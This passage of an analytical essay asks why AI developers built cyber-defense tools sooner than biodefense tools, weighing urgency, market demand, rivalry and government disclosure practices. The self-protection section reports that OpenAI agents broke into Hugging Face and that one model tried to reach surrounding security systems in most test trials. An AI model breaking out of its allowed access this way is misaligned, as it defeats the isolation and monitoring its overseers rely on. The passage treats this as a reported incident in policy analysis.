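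| May 2025 | Anthropic adds precautions for Claude 4 | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" risk | |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI starts testing Aardvark with outsiders; Google DeepMind presents CodeMender |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk for the first time and opens Trusted Access |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing |
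| May 2026 | OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense | OpenAI launches Daybreak |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and announces its $1 billion subsidy |

OpenAI treated a model as High risk in biology about seven months before it did so in cybersecurity. Its concern about biology led first to safeguards, and it did not release GPT-Rosalind until nine months after the biology rating or launch Rosalind Biodefense until more than ten months after. In cybersecurity, however, outsiders were trying Aardvark more than three months before the High rating, and Trusted Access opened in the same month as the rating.

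Urgency also can't explain why OpenAI and Google began cyber programs in 2023 and 2024, when models were still poor at hacking. In late 2023, models completed only 9 percent of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. The Zero Energy results came out on December 1, 2026, after all these programs had started. They can show that the companies' warnings were reasonable, but not why the companies started the programs.

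Urgency does help explain the amounts of money. OpenAI's first cyber fund was $1 million, and its $1 billion commitment came on the day it released its first Critical model. Real attacks mattered too. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

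OpenAI's High rating in biology describes a model that can help novices, while its Critical rating in cybersecurity describes one that can outdo most professionals without help. These ratings don't show which threat was worse, because a novice who spread a deadly virus could do more harm than an expert hacker. OpenAI may therefore have been right to worry about biology earlier, even though its models' hacking skills later reached a higher level on its scale.

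### Biological tools are riskier to share

Defenders can recover from a published software attack. If someone posts an exploit for the calendar program described earlier, the maintainer can fix the flaw, and the exploit stops working against everyone who installs the update. Nobody can update the human immune system as directly. The nearest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine, which can take months or years to develop, and nobody can withdraw published instructions for making a virus in the meantime.

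This difference would make a developer more cautious about sharing biological tools, as OpenAI was. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in June 2025 that 99 percent accuracy at detecting and preventing harmful use would not be enough and that he wanted "near perfection" (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*). OpenAI was worried mainly about novices reproducing threats that experts already understood. A company with such a high standard will naturally work first on blocking answers.

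AI safeguards became stronger. The AI Security Institute compared two leading AI systems released six months apart and found that bypassing the newer one's protections against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort. The institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, which is a good reason to be careful about what a model can do once its safeguards fail.

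However, risk explains restricted access better than it explains a lack of tools. Models that write exploits are also dangerous, and Anthropic and OpenAI responded by vetting users. OpenAI eventually did the same with GPT-Rosalind. It could perhaps have done so sooner, though vetting a laboratory may be harder than vetting a security company.

Much of biodefense also needs little dangerous knowledge. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a better air filter or a plan for allocating hospital beds. Wastewater monitoring is somewhat more sensitive because an attacker could try to avoid it, but the same is true of software that detects hackers. Yet OpenAI released a powerful research model first, and has mostly offered plans, investments and model access for the rest of biodefense. If the risk of sharing were the main obstacle, the safer tools should have appeared much earlier than the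 dangerous ones.

### Companies already buy security software

Businesses paid for code scanners and security consultants long before language models existed, so an AI developer with a good scanner could sell it to customers who already had a budget for one. All three companies now offer such tools to paying customers.

Scanning large programs also suits Anthropic's business model. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), the company reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, 80 percent of it from usage-based sales. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the 12 months to September 30. Many of them presumably have large codebases, and a customer that scans every change to its code will keep using tokens.

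Revenue from security itself is harder to estimate. Franzen's account of the filing gives no separate figure for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits Anthropic's growth to demand for Claude's coding abilities and, more recently, to Mythos, but doesn't divide the revenue between them. Mythos Preview's high price is also weak evidence of security revenue, because the first partners had up to $100 million in credits to use before they paid anything.

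In biology, the market explanation fits the order of releases well. Drug companies, which have large research budgets, were among GPT-Rosalind's first customers. The dedicated biodefense program came six weeks later and offered the model for free. Outbreak alarms and drugs for attacks that may never happen have few possible buyers besides governments, and a government can cancel its drug order after the next election.

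OpenAI was more hopeful about this market in June 2025, when it predicted that safety and security businesses would "pencil out for investors." Valthos and Red Queen Bio did attract investors, but a startup can raise money years before it has a customer, so their funding doesn't yet show that anyone will pay for their products.

A commercial motive explains the giveaways less well. Anthropic scans open-source projects for free, Google doesn't sell Big Sleep, and OpenAI's $1 billion is for organizations with little money. Free scans could win future customers, but if both charging and giving things away count as evidence of a commercial motive, almost nothing could count against it. OpenAI plans for defenders to use up its subsidy by early March 2027, and what it does next will be a better test. The offer will look more like an introductory discount if OpenAI then charges small utilities full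 price, and the commercial explanation will look weaker if it renews the subsidy for those that can't pay.

### Rivalry between the developers

OpenAI launched Daybreak about a month after Anthropic launched Glasswing. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as aimed directly at Anthropic's restricted model. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in both programs. Anthropic also introduced its code scanner in February 2026, a month before OpenAI introduced one, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber within weeks of Glasswing.

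Rivalry probably affected the programs' timing and publicity, but it is a poor explanation for why they exist. OpenAI had opened Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Glasswing, and had used Aardvark on its own code since 2025. A system like that takes too long to build to be a quick response to a competitor's announcement.

The companies may also have acted at similar times because their models became capable at similar times. The AI Security Institute concluded from its tests of GPT-5.5 that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If two companies each find that their new model can break into a test network, both will want to respond, whether or not they are watching each other.

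Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have responded to OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense with a biodefense program of its own. Anthropic did introduce Claude Science two months after GPT-Rosalind, and in August it began giving life scientists access to a Mythos model. So the companies competed for researchers, who are valuable customers, but much less on biodefense. Rivalry seems to have increased work that the companies already had other reasons to do.

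### Governments and disclosure

When an AI agent finds a flaw in someone else's software, the agent's developer can report it through coordinated disclosure. This practice was routine long before these agents existed, and it doesn't require a contract, a license or a new law.

Biology has no comparable routine for outsiders. A developer whose model found a gap in DNA screening could tell the supplier, but there is no public catalog of such gaps, and publishing one might do more harm than good. To detect outbreaks, a hospital needs samples, laboratory staff and a health agency that will act on a warning, so downloading an update isn't enough.

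Governments also wanted help with cybersecurity. DARPA ran a competition for automated software repair before Anthropic or OpenAI had a security product to sell. By May 2026, the Trump administration was considering how to use Mythos to protect federal networks, and the European Commission was discussing access to OpenAI's models, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI could turn to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center for help with small public bodies, since the center already serves thousands of them.

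Cyber defense may have overtaken biodefense because it has more potential customers. Thousands of companies and public bodies can each decide to scan their own code, while a national system for detecting outbreaks needs a few agencies to agree on it and keep paying for it. Government interest alone doesn't explain the gap, because governments also care about biological attacks and have national laboratories and health agencies that work on little else. Lawrence Livermore was one of OpenAI's first biodefense partners.

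Governments can also slow cyber defense, as the US government did when it ordered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended. And they can create demand by law, as the developers have asked Congress to do for synthesis screening.

### Protecting the developers' own systems

Each of the three companies has a lot of software to protect, and a thief who copied a leading model could avoid all its safeguards. Such a company would probably build security tools for itself and offer them to others later. Google used Magika in Gmail before publishing it, and OpenAI tried Aardvark on its own code before giving it to customers. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scans support much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in the future.

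The developers also need to protect themselves from their own models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. OpenAI later turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's production safeguards and gave it some of the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in. The model tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of these trials, while Astra never did.

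OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company added encryption for saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and monitoring of everything the model does in internal use. These measures protect OpenAI and the public from OpenAI's own models, so they aren't defensive applications, but the engineers who build them learn skills useful for defending other networks.

The companies have no similar need for biodefense. They don't run hospitals or vaccine factories, and an outbreak detector wouldn't protect their models. Self-protection can therefore explain why they had security experts and half-finished tools to build on. It is a much weaker explanation for why they later helped small banks and water utilities, which have little to do with the safety of an AI company's servers.

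### Are the programs marketing?

Critics who call the programs marketing can make a good case without denying that the tools work. Because OpenAI hasn't said how large a discount its $1 billion represents, The Next Web argues that the sum describes "the size of the gesture rather than the size of the benefit." It also notes that the offer places OpenAI's models inside the organizations that run water treatment and regional banking. Switching to another supplier could be difficult once staff depend on the models.

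The warnings can also work as advertisements. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling customers that the model is powerful, and limiting access to selected partners can make those partners look privileged. Anthropic was a few months from selling shares when it publicized Mythos's discoveries, and OpenAI was preparing for its own listing. Most of the flaws Mythos found stayed secret, so outsiders could not check the reported totals.

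Security professionals also object that the programs emphasize the problem AI companies are best at solving. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, told CyberScoop that the damage from a break-in depends on how far an intruder can move before anyone notices. Finding flaws faster doesn't limit that movement. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps made a similar point about the routes from a first foothold to an organization's most important systems. Both men's companies sell products for the problems they describe, but the point is sound. The Next Web raises staffing as another limit, since a rural water authority "still has the same two engineers" after it gets a better scanner.

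Anthropic has answered some of this. In its May update, it explained that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk, so it offered totals and examples until it could publish them. It also admitted that the main problem was no longer finding flaws, but that people couldn't check and repair them fast enough. It has since kept publishing figures that make its program look slow. Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation still leaves it plenty of room to pursue profit. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

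Part of OpenAI's reply is that it doesn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." This is a principled reason for broad access and also a good sales argument. OpenAI also offers training and hands-on support. According to Help Net Security, after the attacks on water systems, the teams that OpenAI helped reviewed their code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running. Help Net Security doesn't report how many flaws they fixed, but OpenAI evidently gave them more than a free account.

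The critics' case is weaker if they mean that the companies invented the danger. The AI Security Institute, a British government body with no investors to attract, found rapid progress in its tests of models from both companies. The programs also held back the companies' own work. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development.

Even at list price, Glasswing's $100 million in credits equals only about 3 percent of the $3.17 billion that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen. A company would gladly pay that little for either the publicity or the good the credits could do, so the cost doesn't show which motive Anthropic had. Critics are most convincing when they question the benefits, because the companies have shown that their models can find flaws but have given far less evidence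 that small defenders are safer.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Most cyber tools fit several explanations. Codex Security, for example, is easy to test, sells to companies and protects OpenAI's own code. A few other cases are more informative because they fit some explanations but not others.

Google's SynthID watermark spread to more than 180 billion images and videos, although Google didn't sell it as a security product. Neither a market for security software nor a sudden emergency easily explains that spread. Ease of use is a much better explanation, because Google can add the watermark automatically, a program can check for it, and nobody outside the company has to approve a patch or run an experiment. Google may also have wanted to protect its reputation, but it would have had that motive even if the watermark had been slow and expensive.

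OpenAI's text watermark was also software, and it had been ready for about three years when the European rules took effect in August 2026. OpenAI held it back partly because some users disliked it, and released it in response to those rules. A company may hold back even a tool that is cheap and easy to test if releasing it could drive customers away. Cyber defense had no such conflict, because a company that buys a coding agent will usually be glad if it also finds security flaws.

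OpenAI was willing to share GPT-Rosalind, a powerful model, with vetted organizations, so biological risk was not an absolute barrier. It began with drug discovery, which favors the market explanation, although drug companies were also a fairly safe choice because they have secure laboratories and can check the model's suggestions. Outbreak detection is a better test of whether the market or the risk mattered more. It is less dangerous than help with virus experiments and is partly a software problem, but its main customers are governments. OpenAI invested in an outbreak detection startup instead of building its own product, which suggests that weak demand was a larger obstacle than danger.

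Urgency and a ready market don't fully explain OpenAI's choice of tools. Honeypots and tailored threat intelligence also belong to cybersecurity and have business customers, but OpenAI didn't build dedicated tools for them as it did for finding software flaws. It concentrated on code, where its agents could test their work and it already had a product for programmers.

Synthesis screening could next test whether weak demand or the risk of sharing biological models has kept developers from releasing tools. A developer could build and evaluate a screening tool largely in software, but a DNA supplier has limited reason to pay for one while its competitors can skip the checks. If Congress makes screening mandatory and the developers then release tools for it, weak demand probably held them back. If suppliers start looking for better tools and the developers still don't release any, the risk of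 sharing models will look like the better explanation.
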